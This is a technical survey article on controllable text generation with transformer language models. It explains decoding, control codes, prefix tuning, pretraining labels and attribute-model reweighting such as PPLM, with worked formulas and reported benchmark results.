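# Controllable text generation with transformer language models: methods, evaluation and the limits set by poor interpretability

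## What it means to control a language model's text

Controllable text generation means making a language model produce text with a property chosen beforehand, such as a cheerful tone, a topic, a particular word, a length, or a file format that another program can read. Applications include customer-service systems that must stay polite whatever the customer types and tools that must turn a doctor's notes into a form with fixed fields. Researchers also speak of "controlled" and "constrained" generation, and the literature often uses these terms interchangeably, as Gârbacea and Mei (2022) note in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*.

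Nearly all current work on controllable text generation uses the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. A transformer computes probabilities for the next word. It has no built-in setting for tone or format, so every method of control shifts or restricts those probabilities.

### How a transformer produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Given "So long and thanks for", an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a good model assigns a high probability to "all" and a very low one to "wasn't".

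Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers comes to 27 tokens. Software replaces each token with an index number, then replaces that number with a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token in training. In a small model the list might have 768 entries.

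These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer first applies attention, which blends into a token's vector some information from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin show why this matters with the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The sentence could go on "was too tired" or "was too wide", so the vector for "it" has to draw on both "chicken" and "road". At its simplest, attention is a weighted sum:

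$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here x_j is the vector of token j, and the weights α_ij are positive, add up to one and grow with the similarity between tokens i and j. Real transformers compare and combine learned transformations of the vectors, and run many such comparisons in parallel. After attention, a small network processes each token's vector separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the vector it received and passes the sum to the next layer.

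A model's activations are the intermediate numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They are computed anew for each text, while the model's weights are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which outputs a vector of 16,384 numbers per token, so the layer outputs alone amount to about two million numbers per token. People know little about what most of these numbers represent, which is one reason control is hard to guarantee.

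At the top of the stack, the model turns the last token's vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

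Decoding is the procedure that picks the next token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". It gives the same output every time for the same input, and the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so it would pick "that" about 8% of the time. But a real vocabulary contains thousands of odd tokens, and although each is very improbable, together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences.

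Most systems therefore sample from an adjusted distribution. One adjustment divides all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Other schemes keep only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold (top-p sampling). The system then appends the chosen token and runs the network again, repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end.

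This loop never revises a token once it is in the text, and every later token has to fit with it. This makes it harder to meet requirements that concern the text as a whole. In a rhyming couplet, for example, the first line has to end on a word that the second line can rhyme with, but the system chooses that word before it has generated any of the second line.

### Adding a condition

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Controllable generation adds one more thing to the "given" side. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models*, describe the goal as producing a text Y that satisfies a control condition C. Written out token by token, the formula is:

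$$P(Y \mid C) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}, C)$$

The formula does not specify what C is or how the model receives it. In the work that Zhang and colleagues survey, C may be a sentiment, a topic or a set of keywords. It may also be the style or identity of a speaker, a genre such as the couplet, a sequence of events for a story, or a table of data to put into words. The model usually receives a source text or prompt along with C.

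Their example pairs the condition "positive sentiment" with the prompt "I am always", and the desired output is "I am always happy to see you". Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any condition the model gives "late" a probability of 0.30 as the next word, "tired" 0.25 and "happy" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words. An effective method might raise "happy" to 0.70 and lower "late" and "tired" to 0.05 each. If "to", "see" and "you" then follow with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the full continuation has a probability of 0.70 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.13. Without the condition, and with the same probabilities for the later words, it would be about 0.04.

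The sentence is now three and a half times as likely, but one draw in ten still begins with "late" or "tired". The first word also doesn't determine the sentiment, which depends on the whole sentence, and the model has to choose each word before the sentence is finished. For example, "I am always happy when you leave" sounds positive at first but turns out to be an insult, while "I am always tired after a day this good" sounds negative until its last few words.

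A system must also produce good text while meeting the condition. A program that answered every prompt with "Wonderful!" would control sentiment perfectly but be useless. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore also require fluency, helpfulness and diversity. For a request for advice on growing tomatoes, they give the failed output "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but ungrammatical. Their example of unhelpful control is a system that answers an insulting remark about a child with "I can't answer". That reply is harmless, but a better one would explain what is wrong with the remark. Much of the field's history concerns this trade-off, since enforcing C more strongly tends to reduce the quality of Y.

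Liang and colleagues also point out that a condition can apply without anyone stating it. A user may explicitly ask for a Shakespearean style, but will also expect the answer to be free of abuse without asking for that, so the developer has to add this condition.

### Kinds of condition and kinds of task

Zhang and colleagues sort conditions by the level of language they concern. Semantic conditions concern content, such as topic, emotion or the absence of toxic language. The survey describes them as the reverse of text-understanding tasks, since the generator is given the label a classifier would return, such as "positive", and produces the sentence. Structural conditions concern how the text is organized, for instance the order of events in a story or the data that a description must follow. Lexical conditions concern vocabulary, typically keywords that must appear. Gârbacea and Mei use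 finer categories, with separate headings for format and syntax, but the differences matter little for what follows.

The same survey groups the applications into seven families. Only the first example in the table comes from the survey; the others illustrate its descriptions.

| Task family | Example of an input | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-based generation | Positive sentiment; "I am always" | "I am always happy to see you" |
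| Dialogue | Persona: a retired nurse, polite and brief. Message: "My knee hurts after running." | "Sorry to hear that. On my old ward we'd have told you to rest it." |
| Storytelling | Storyline: storm, lost boat, rescue | "The storm broke at dusk. By midnight the boat had drifted out with Ana aboard, and the lifeboat only found her at dawn." |
| Data-to-text | Leeds; Tuesday; rain; high of 7 °C | "Leeds will be wet on Tuesday, with a high of 7 °C." |
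| Data augmentation | "Book a table in Rome for two"; change the city to Oslo and the number to five | "Book a table in Oslo for five" |
| Debiasing | "Every nurse should bring her badge" | "All nurses should bring their badges" |
| Format control | Two rhyming lines of five words each, about snow | "Snow came down all night / and turned the rooftops white" |

In data augmentation, the output is training data for another system, and the purpose of control is to get many varied sentences whose correct labels are known in advance. In debiasing, the input can also be a biased model, and the output is then a model that produces less biased text.

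Liang and colleagues object to the list's inclusion of table-to-text generation, which they say blurs the line between controlled generation and ordinary language modelling. Gârbacea and Mei leave out data-to-text generation altogether because they distinguish a "condition", a testable statement about the input, from a "constraint", a testable statement about the output. In machine translation, the source sentence is a condition, while a demand that the translation be polite, or use a client's preferred term for a product, is a constraint. By that standard, a weather table is a condition, and the output is constrained only when someone adds a requirement such as "mention every figure, and no others". Zhang and colleagues, like most of the literature, use "control condition" for both.

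### Hard and soft constraints, and what a guarantee is

Successful control is easier to verify for some requirements than for others. A hard constraint is one that a program can check as met or not met, such as containing the word "material", having more than thirty sentences, or being valid JSON (a common format for passing data between programs). *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives response length, keywords and output format as the standard examples. A soft constraint, such as a friendly tone, is met to a degree, and a person or another model has to judge it, so the result depends partly on the judge. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction following, replaced one judging model with another and found that the tested models' scores moved by 5 to 9 points, although their ranking stayed stable.

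Lexical and format conditions are mostly hard, while semantic ones are mostly soft. Storylines fall in between because a program can confirm that the words "storm" and "rescue" appear in that order but can hardly confirm that the story connects them coherently.

How strict a requirement is differs from how firmly a method enforces it. "Include the word *material*" is a hard constraint even when the only way to enforce it is to ask the model to comply. Gârbacea and Mei connect strictness and enforcement when they describe soft-constrained methods, which only prime the model with the desired words and accept text on related subjects. They note that such methods are easier to build but likely to omit some of the words, especially when there are several and they are largely unrelated.

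A model usually obeys a constraint if most of its outputs satisfy it over some collection of prompts, for example if 99% are valid JSON, whereas a guarantee covers every output for every prompt, including prompts that nobody has tried. A company that generates 1,000 independent documents at a 99% success rate should expect about ten broken ones, and its chance of getting none is about 1 in 23,000. Testing can't provide a guarantee either, because a thousand clean trials are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%.

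Control also gets harder as constraints are added. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports 369,753 programmatic checks on 15 models, with one to twelve constraints per prompt. With eight constraints per prompt, one model met about 41% of them individually but satisfied all eight only 5.7% of the time. If the failures had been independent, that figure would have been below 0.1%, so successes evidently cluster in the same responses. Even the strongest model's rate of satisfying every constraint dropped below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models dropped below 50% at three or fewer. On *ComplexIF*, which sets its constraints over several turns of conversation, most models' pass rate with three constraints was about a third of their rate with one.

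Better models will meet constraints more often, which is enough for many uses, but ordinary sampling cannot guarantee that they always will. Softmax raises e to the power of each token's score, so even a forbidden token with a very low score has a probability above zero and will appear over enough draws. Top-k and top-p sampling remove some tokens entirely, but they select by probability without checking the constraint, so they may keep a forbidden token or remove one that the format needs. Greedy decoding removes the randomness and makes the output for a given prompt repeatable, but it does not guarantee that the output for the next prompt will meet the constraint.

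Only a step that enforces a rule directly can guarantee that the text follows it. The system can remove forbidden tokens from the candidates before sampling each token, or check the finished text and discard it if it fails, though it may then produce no output at all. It can also build the text around the required parts. POINTER, a modified transformer that Zhang and colleagues describe, starts from the required words and inserts others between them in successive rounds, so the finished sentence is sure to contain them. However, the model needs training from scratch, and its text is usually less fluent than that of a model writing left to right.

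Such guarantees cover only what the check tests. A valid JSON file can contain false data, and an essay can include the word "material" in a meaningless sentence. Guarantees for soft constraints are even weaker because there is no agreed test for them. Developers can guarantee that a particular classifier will label every output "friendly", but readers may disagree with the label.

### Where a method can intervene

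Someone can influence a model's output at four points in the generation process described above: the weights, the prompt, the activations and the decoding step. Liang and colleagues organize the field in much the same way, separating methods used during training from those used while the model is running.

Changing a model's weights requires training. Developers can train a new model on text labelled with its properties, continue training an existing model on suitable examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that have the desired property. Most of the work happens before the model is used, and the model then keeps the tendency it has learned. Training can also target requirements that can only be tested on finished text. Jurafsky and Martin describe training in which a program checks each response for keywords, length or JSON format and rewards the model when the response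 passes. Gârbacea and Mei argued in 2022 that such requirements could not be introduced during training, but this is no longer true. Training on these checks makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it, because softmax still gives every token some probability.

Prompting puts a request, or a few examples of the desired output, into the text that the model continues, without changing the model's weights. It works poorly on a model that has only learned to predict web text. For example, an early GPT model answered "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." Instruction tuning trains a model further on large collections of requests paired with suitable responses, so that it carries out requests instead of merely continuing them. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues classify prompting as a form of fine-tuning, partly because some "prompts" are vectors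 optimised by training. Liang and colleagues criticise this choice in theirs.

A method can also alter the network's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector to those of some layer. A prompt changes the activations too, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, but through the model's ordinary processing of text. Adding a vector bypasses that processing, so it can produce states that no prompt would have produced, which makes its side effects harder to foresee.

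Decoding is the last step, after the network has computed a score for each possible next token. A method that acts at this step can raise the probability of tokens that a separate classifier rates highly, or delete tokens that would break a rule. It needs access only to the scores, not to the inside of the network. Deleting tokens makes strict guarantees about format possible.

Which of these four methods a person can use depends on the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can use all four on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. Outsiders reach a closed model through a website or a programming interface, so they can use only the prompt and whatever training or decoding options the company offers.

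## From 2019: training a control label into the model

One way to control what a language model writes is to train it on texts that each begin with a label, called a control code. If every product review in the training data follows the word "Reviews", the model learns what sort of text comes after that word, and a user can later type "Reviews" to get similar text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at the software company Salesforce trained a large transformer with control codes.

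### CTRL

The CTRL model has 1.63 billion parameters, more than any other publicly released language model of its day, and was trained on 140 GB of text. Each document's control code came from its source, so nobody had to label the text by hand. Amazon reviews got "Reviews" and Project Gutenberg books got "Books". Reddit posts got a code for their forum, such as "Legal" for a legal advice forum or "Horror" for a forum of scary stories. There were about 50 codes. A star rating from 1.0 to 5.0 could follow "Reviews", and for general web pages the code was "Links" plus the page's address.

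The training software cut the text into stretches of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code at the start of each one, so the model always had it in view. Training then minimized this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{i} \log p_\theta\left(x_i^k \mid x_{<i}^k,\, c^k\right)$$

Here x_i^k is the i-th token of stretch k, c^k is that stretch's code and θ is the model's weights. This is ordinary next-token prediction conditioned on the code.

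Keskar and colleagues also changed the decoding step. If the prompt is a question about the capital of Australia, a good model gives "Canberra" the highest probability, but random sampling will sometimes pick Sydney or Perth. Greedy decoding avoids that mistake but tends to repeat phrases. As a compromise, they decoded almost greedily and divided the score of every token already in the text by a penalty of about 1.2. A repeated token with a score of 6.0 drops to 5.0 and ranks below an unused token at 5.5. The formula as written has a flaw, because dividing a negative score by 1.2 raises it. The penalty is not used in training and works independently of the control codes.

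### What the codes could and could not change

Changing the code changed the text a great deal, even when the prompt stayed the same. Given the prompt "A knife", the code "Horror" led to a stabbing and a weeping spider, while "Reviews" led to "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." Invented web addresses also controlled the text. A CNN-style address about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced Bush and Blair when it contained the year 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. Some codes could be combined in ways absent from the training data. For example, a diet forum's code combined with a translation template gave alternating English and German sentences about losing weight.

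Each code stands for a source, however, and sources differ from one another in many ways. The loss rewards the model for reproducing all of these differences and has no term for the one property a user wants to control. Given the prompt "My neighbor is", the "Legal" code produced text about a neighbor threatening to sue over a swimming pool, so a user who wanted only the forum's style would also have got its subject matter.

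Keskar and colleagues used the model with Bayes' rule to estimate which source was most likely to have produced a given sentence. The top result for "Global warming is a lie." was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. They warned that the model had learned only correlations between sources and the views that appear in them.

CTRL's set of codes was also fixed. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which introduced a rival method, found CTRL codes for only five of its seven test topics, with none for "military" or "space". For positive or negative sentiment, it had to use the "Reviews" code with a high or low rating, so the condition also specified a product review.

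Adding a control code took a lot of computation because the model had to learn the code's meaning by training on text labeled with it, which changes the model's weights. The original training had taken about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialized AI hardware. Developers could continue training the existing model instead of starting again, but they would still be updating all 1.63 billion weights, and would have to store another full copy of the model if they wanted to keep the original.

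### Prefix tuning

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, avoided most of this cost by leaving the model's weights alone. They trained only a prefix, a short series of vectors that sits in front of the input. Later tokens attend to these vectors as they would to real words, but the vectors need not correspond to any word. The prefix also supplies its own activations at every layer, where an ordinary prompt supplies only the input to the first. In symbols, the activations h at position i are

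$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i] & \text{if } i \text{ is in the prefix} \\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where P_θ is the table of learned numbers, z_i is the token at position i, and φ stands for the frozen weights. Training uses the usual next-token loss but adjusts only the prefix. Because adjusting it directly proved unstable, Li and Liang generated it from a smaller table through an extra network, which they discarded afterwards.

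In GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters, each prefix position takes about 49,000 numbers. A prefix of five to ten positions is roughly 0.1% of the model's size. Many prefixes can share one copy of the model, which can process requests with different prefixes in the same batch.

Li and Liang tested the method on turning tables into sentences, scoring the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written references on a scale of 0 to 100. On restaurant descriptions, the prefix scored 69.7 and full fine-tuning scored 68.2. On a broader collection of facts, the prefix scored 55.1 and fine-tuning 46.5. Most of that gap came from categories absent from the training data, where the prefix scored 45.6 and fine-tuning 27.7. With a larger GPT-2, the scores on those categories were closer, at 47.7 and 43.1. The prefix also did better with only 50 to 500 training examples, by 2.9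 points on average. It did slightly worse at summarizing news articles, even with a prefix 2% of the model's size.

Control at every layer mattered. When Li and Liang trained only the input vectors of ten prefix positions and let the model compute the later layers, the restaurant score fell from 69.7 to 62.2. A written prompt is even more restricted, so they took the lower score as an upper bound on what searching for the best wording could achieve with that model.

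### Contrastive prefixes

Those tests concerned tasks, not attributes such as sentiment. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, applied prefixes to attributes and found that training each one separately left something out. A "negative" prefix learns to make negative reviews likely, but nothing in its training tells the "positive" prefix to make them unlikely. They therefore trained the prefixes together and added a second loss:

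$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\log \frac{p(x \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')}$$

The fraction is the probability of a training text x under the correct prefix y, divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the prefixes. If a negative review is three times as likely under the negative prefix as under the positive one, the fraction is 3/4 and the loss is 0.29. If training raises the ratio to nine to one, the loss falls to 0.11. Qian and colleagues weighted this loss at 0.2 and the ordinary next-token prediction loss at 0.8.

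The table shows their results with GPT-2 Medium. The second column is for the same model with a sentence such as "This is a negative review:" in front of the prompt. All figures are percentages from automatic classifiers, and higher is better except for toxicity.

| Requirement | No control | Written instruction | Plain prefix | Contrastive prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 43.8 | 71.6 | 65.1 | 79.9 |
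| Positive sentiment | 56.2 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 83.3 |
| One of 4 news topics | 25.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 91.6 |
| One of 14 encyclopedia topics | 7.2 | 46.6 | 56.5 | 90.3 |
| Toxicity | 57.4 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 21.7 |

The second loss helped most with the 14 topics and with toxicity, which the model has to avoid. With only 24 examples per topic, the method reached 80.6% on the 14 topics. Generation took 0.64 seconds per text, compared with 0.51 without control. But a plain prefix, which has to be trained, was worse than a single written sentence at producing negative reviews. Qian and colleagues stated that their method makes an attribute more likely but does not guarantee it, and *LiFi* (2024) describes prefix methods in general as efficient but weak in control.

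### The properties that nobody labelled

A prefix has the same weakness as CTRL's codes, because it also learns properties its training texts share besides the labelled one. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, measured this effect with sentiment prefixes trained on IMDb film reviews. Their topic classifier put up to 98% of these reviews under "science and technology", presumably because none of its four news categories fits films. Text from a plain sentiment prefix had the right sentiment 71.9% of the time but scored 90.6% for the unrequested topic. In one example, a contrastive prefix for positive sentiment continued the prompt "The last time" with "I saw the film, I didn't like it", which is still about films but has the wrong sentiment.

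The contrastive loss does little about this, because whatever the positive and negative prefixes share cancels out of the fraction. If both make film-review wording twice as likely, the ratio stays the same. Ma and colleagues found that the topic score lay 40.6 points from a neutral 50 with plain prefixes and 39.9 points with contrastive ones.

Their remedy was to train an additional, general prefix on the whole dataset, so that it picks up what all the reviews share. At each step the model runs once with each prefix, and the system combines the two sets of token scores:

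$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\alpha\, z_{\text{specific}} - (\alpha - 1)\, z_{\text{general}}\right)$$

With α = 2, a word such as "film" that scores 5 under both prefixes stays at 5. "Wonderful", which scores 4 under the positive prefix and 3 under the general one, rises to 5. Adding this to contrastive prefixes raised the share of correct sentiment from 78.7% to 89.0%. But the topic score moved only to 34.7 points from neutral, compared with 27.5 for GPT-2 without any control, so much of the unwanted topic remained. Generation also took nearly twice as long.

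### Several attributes at once

Unlabelled properties cause more trouble when a user wants to control two attributes at once. Datasets with labels for both are rare, so researchers usually train a sentiment prefix on film reviews and a topic prefix on news. Each prefix also makes the text more like its own training data. In tests by Yuxuan Gu's group, contrastive prefixes scored 89.5% on sentiment and 86.7% on topic when used separately. Concatenating them with a third prefix to reduce toxicity lowered those scores to 67.3% and 71.8%.

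Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, explain the loss geometrically. They treat each sentence as a point in a space, where positive sentences form one cloud and sports sentences another. Earlier methods in effect steered towards the midpoint between the two clouds' centers. This works if the clouds are round and overlap, but if they are shaped like two crescents that touch at one tip, the midpoint lies in neither cloud.

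Multi CTG first builds a space in which an encoder represents each training sentence as a point. A small network turns the point into a prefix, and a reconstruction loss trains the system so that a frozen GPT-2 can reproduce the sentence from that prefix. A second loss keeps competing attributes, such as positive and negative sentiment, apart. A third pulls together the centers of the sentiment, topic and toxicity datasets, to reduce the differences that come only from their sources.

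The system then searches for a point where the wanted attributes overlap. It starts from random points and keeps those closest to examples of every attribute. For each one, it finds the nearest positive sentences, the nearest sports sentences and so on, and moves the point to their average. After several rounds it picks the best candidate and converts it into a prefix. Across eight combinations of sentiment, topic and non-toxicity, Gu and colleagues report an average improvement of at least 7.3% over earlier methods, most of it in sentiment and topic.

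Multi CTG loses some of the flexibility of prefixes. Ma and colleagues point out that its prefixes depend on a shared space, so adding an attribute means retraining all of them. Their own separately trained prefixes averaged 86.5% on the same three requirements, against 87.0% for Multi CTG, but scored clearly lower on sentiment (77.8% against 85.7%).

Gu's group then tried to make the space itself simpler. Their next system, Prior CTG, which *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) describes, learns a reversible mapping from the irregular space to one in which each attribute forms a bell-shaped Gaussian cloud. Averaging works much better between clouds of that shape. The system chooses a point there, maps it back and generates from it. For a point x in the original space and its counterpart z in the simple one, the probability densities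 for attribute a are related by

$$p(x \mid a) = \pi(z \mid a)\, \left|\det \frac{dz}{dx}\right|$$

The last factor measures how much the mapping stretches space around the point, and it is the same for every attribute. So if z is more typical of positive than of negative text, x is too. The paper also proves that a point with an attribute keeps it when mapped back. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a point is defined as having the attribute wherever the density is above zero, and a Gaussian is above zero everywhere. Neither result covers the final step, in which GPT-2 turns the point into words.

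When controlling one attribute at a time, Prior CTG reached 97.1% on sentiment and 95.9% on topic, compared with 92.5% and 90.4% for Multi CTG. Its text was less predictable to a language model (a perplexity of 54 against 46), which researchers usually read as a sign of lower fluency. The developers made these measurements themselves. A later study, *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026), set out to compare controlled generation systems on equal terms.

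### Labels return to pretraining

While this work kept the model frozen, other researchers returned to CTRL's approach of labelling text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used two labels, "good" and "bad". An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training data, for example for toxicity, and the matching label went in front of it. The model could then learn from offensive text without imitating it, since users would always ask for "good". Discarding the bad documents also worked, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method tested.

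The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Labelling cut the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Introducing the labels earlier also helped. On a test of leaking personal information, a model trained with labels throughout produced 0.0013 detected items per character, compared with 0.0018 when the labels began halfway through training and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth.

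Two things limit how far the "good" label can be relied on. Korbak and colleagues scored the output with the same tools that had assigned the labels, so the results show only that the model avoids what those tools flag. And when another model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output, the scores for bad output rose over ten rounds with no sign of levelling off, although they stayed well below those of a model trained without labels.

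From 2025, developers also used labels to make pretraining more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) introduces MeCo, a method that puts each document's web address in front of it, much as CTRL did, then drops the addresses near the end of pretraining so that the model also works without them. This sped up pretraining by up to 33%, and a suitable address in the prompt could still reduce harmful output. The researchers did not know why the method worked and did not test whether the effect survives later training.

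*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, was trained on examples labelled with their content type, language, domain and source. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, the labels stayed in the input, but the model was no longer trained to predict them. *MAPLE* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison on news text, using models that differ only in whether their training documents carried an address, country and continent. Testing each model with and without those labels separates the effect of the labels in training from their effect when the model is used.

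### A separate channel for the label

The most ambitious version so far comes from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*. They start from the observation that a model without labels has to guess what kind of text it is in. If s is the kind of text and "past" is the text so far, the next-token probability is an average over the possibilities:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{past}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{past})\; P(\text{next} \mid \text{past},\, s)$$

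The first factor in the sum depends only on the text so far, so whoever writes that text can shift the model's guess about s. A few sentences in the style of Reddit may make the model continue in that style. Supplying s directly removes the guess from the formula. But a model learns to rely on a label only to the extent that the label adds information that is missing from the preceding text.

Mancelle-3B has about three billion parameters and 844 labels. To create the labels, the researchers ran short segments of web text through an existing model and a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many rarely active features. They kept the features that seemed meaningful and merged similar ones. During training, one network reads the labels for the coming segment, including some that don't apply, and a second network writes the text. Information passes only from the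 first network to the second, so the prompt cannot overwrite a label. The researchers also spliced together pieces of different documents, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next and the labels more useful. If the user supplies no labels, the model predicts its own.

They then steered the model towards 50 concepts and let attackers add text to the prompt to remove them. Against an attacker that repeatedly rewrote its text, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score. Two stronger models of similar size, steered by ordinary written instructions, kept 26% and 19%. Pythia-2.8B, an older open model that the researchers had trained to follow steering instructions in its prompt, kept 85%, and without an attack, steering affected it more strongly than Mancelle-3B. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated 21 of Pythia's 47 successfully steered concepts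 but only 2 of Mancelle's 37. A smaller version of Mancelle also resisted attacks far better than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, which suggests that the resistance comes from the design itself.

This protection covers only attacks made through the prompt. Anyone who has the weights can write directly into the model's internal vectors and remove most of the steering. Mancelle-3B is also weak by current standards, scoring 35% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%.

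The model's labels also don't reliably do what their names suggest. When Castillo and colleagues chose labels by matching their descriptions to a requested concept, the resulting combination had a similarity of 0.03 to the one they had derived from example texts, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A trained correction raised this to 0.41. They had chosen a broad set of labels so that users could express new concepts as mixtures without retraining. But even before the attack, 13 of the 50 concepts did not count as successfully steered, compared with three for the Pythia model that was given its instruction in the prompt.

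## From 2019: reweighting each next word with an attribute model

A developer can also control a language model's output without changing the model, by adjusting its probabilities for each next word. At each step, a second model, called an attribute model, estimates how well each candidate word suits the required attribute, and the system combines these estimates with the language model's probabilities. The attribute model can be far smaller than the language model, and only it needs training when the attribute changes.

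### Bayes' rule, one word at a time

The way to combine the numbers follows from Bayes' rule. Write x_{<t} for the text so far, x_t for a candidate next word, x_{≤t} for the text including that word, and a for the attribute. Then

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p(a \mid x_{\le t})}{p(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

The language model already computes the first factor on top. The attribute model supplies the second, which is the probability that the text will have the attribute if it continues with this word. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the system can drop it and rescale the results to add up to one. Many methods also raise the attribute probability to a power w, the strength of control:

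$$p_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p(a \mid x_{\le t})^{w}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", the attribute is positive sentiment, and only three words can come next. The numbers in the first two columns are invented.

| Next word | Language model | Chance of a positive sentence | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
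| cold | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| served | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

For w = 1, the products are 0.18, 0.03 and 0.25. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the fourth column.

If the attribute model is accurate, w = 1 gives the same result as letting the language model write many sentences and keeping only the positive ones. A few positive sentences begin "The soup was cold", for example when the soup is gazpacho, so "cold" keeps a 7% share. At w = 2 that share almost vanishes, and "served" is no longer the most probable word, although it is neutral. At w = 5 nearly nine sentences in ten call the soup wonderful. The text is now more reliably positive, but also less varied and further from what the model would normally write.

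With a perfect attribute model, nobody would need a strength above 1. Any word that ruled out a positive ending would get an attribute probability of zero, so every finished sentence would be positive. Developers raise w because real attribute models make mistakes, and the main reason for the mistakes is that the text is only half written. An ordinary sentiment classifier learns from complete texts. Here it has to forecast, which means averaging over every way the language model might go on:

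$$p(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{\text{endings}} p(\text{ending} \mid x_{\le t})\; p(a \mid x_{\le t}, \text{ending})$$

GPT-2, the model that most of the early work used, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible endings of 20 tokens, too many to enumerate. An ordinary classifier would also have to run once for each of the 50,000 candidates before the system could choose a single token. The early methods differ mainly in how they get around these two problems.

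### PPLM: changing the activations by gradient

Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues, most of them at Uber, introduced PPLM in *Plug and Play Language Models*. PPLM changes the language model's activations to make suitable words more probable, instead of scoring the candidates one by one.

As a transformer writes, it stores some of its activations for each earlier token, so that later tokens can attend to them. Call this store H. At each step PPLM runs the language model and asks the attribute model for log p(a | x). It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which shows how each stored number would have to change to raise that value. The system moves the store a small distance in that direction:

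$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here ΔH is the total change so far, α is the step size and γ controls how far the system evens out large and small gradients. After 3 to 10 such updates, the system runs the language model again with the altered store and samples a token. It repeats this procedure for the next token. Steering vectors also change activations, but they add a fixed direction that needs no gradient during generation.

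The attribute model can be just a list of words on a topic, in which case p(a | x) is the total probability that the language model gives those words as the next token. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters per attribute. Its input is the average of the language model's output vectors over the text.

PPLM scores the text so far plus only one more token. Because that token hasn't been chosen yet, PPLM uses a weighted average of the possible tokens. Without constraints, its updates would push the model to produce nonsense that the classifier scores highly. To prevent this, PPLM penalizes updates that move the next-token probabilities far from their original values, and it samples from a blend of the new and original probabilities.

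Dathathri and colleagues had people judge text that GPT-2 Medium generated with and without the gradient updates. They also tried generating several texts and keeping the one the attribute model scored highest.

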